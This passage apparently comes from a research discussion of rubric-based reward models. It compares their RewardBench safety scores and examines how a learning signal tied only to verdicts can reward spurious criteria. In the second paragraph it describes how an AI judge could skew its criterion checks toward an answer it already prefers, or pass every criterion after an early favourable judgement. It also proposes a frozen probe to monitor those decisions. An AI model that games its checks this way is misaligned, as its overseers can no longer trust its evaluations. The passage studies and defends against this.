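That result shows the limit of this learning signal. The rubric has its own reward, but that reward depends only on the verdict, so a criterion that predicts people's preferences by accident is rewarded as much as one that explains them. Some evidence suggests that such criteria don't transfer well. When Chen and colleagues tested these judges on all of RewardBench, Rubric-ARM scored 59.3% on safety and Rubric-ARROW 63.8%, while the older Rubric-RM scored 83.9%. The systems also differ in other parts of their training, so the reward may not be the only cause.

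The rubric writer is not given the answers, but the judge is, so bias towards an answer can affect the checks more easily than the criteria. Rubric-ARM's format reward requires an explanation for each criterion but doesn't require it to be correct, so the judge can still skew the checks towards the answer it prefers. Rubric-ARROW's judge is given one answer at a time, so it cannot favour one over the other, but an early judgement that the answer is good could still lead it to pass every criterion. A frozen probe like STEP-GRM's could check those decisions during training, using criteria that a separate model wrote without access to either answer.
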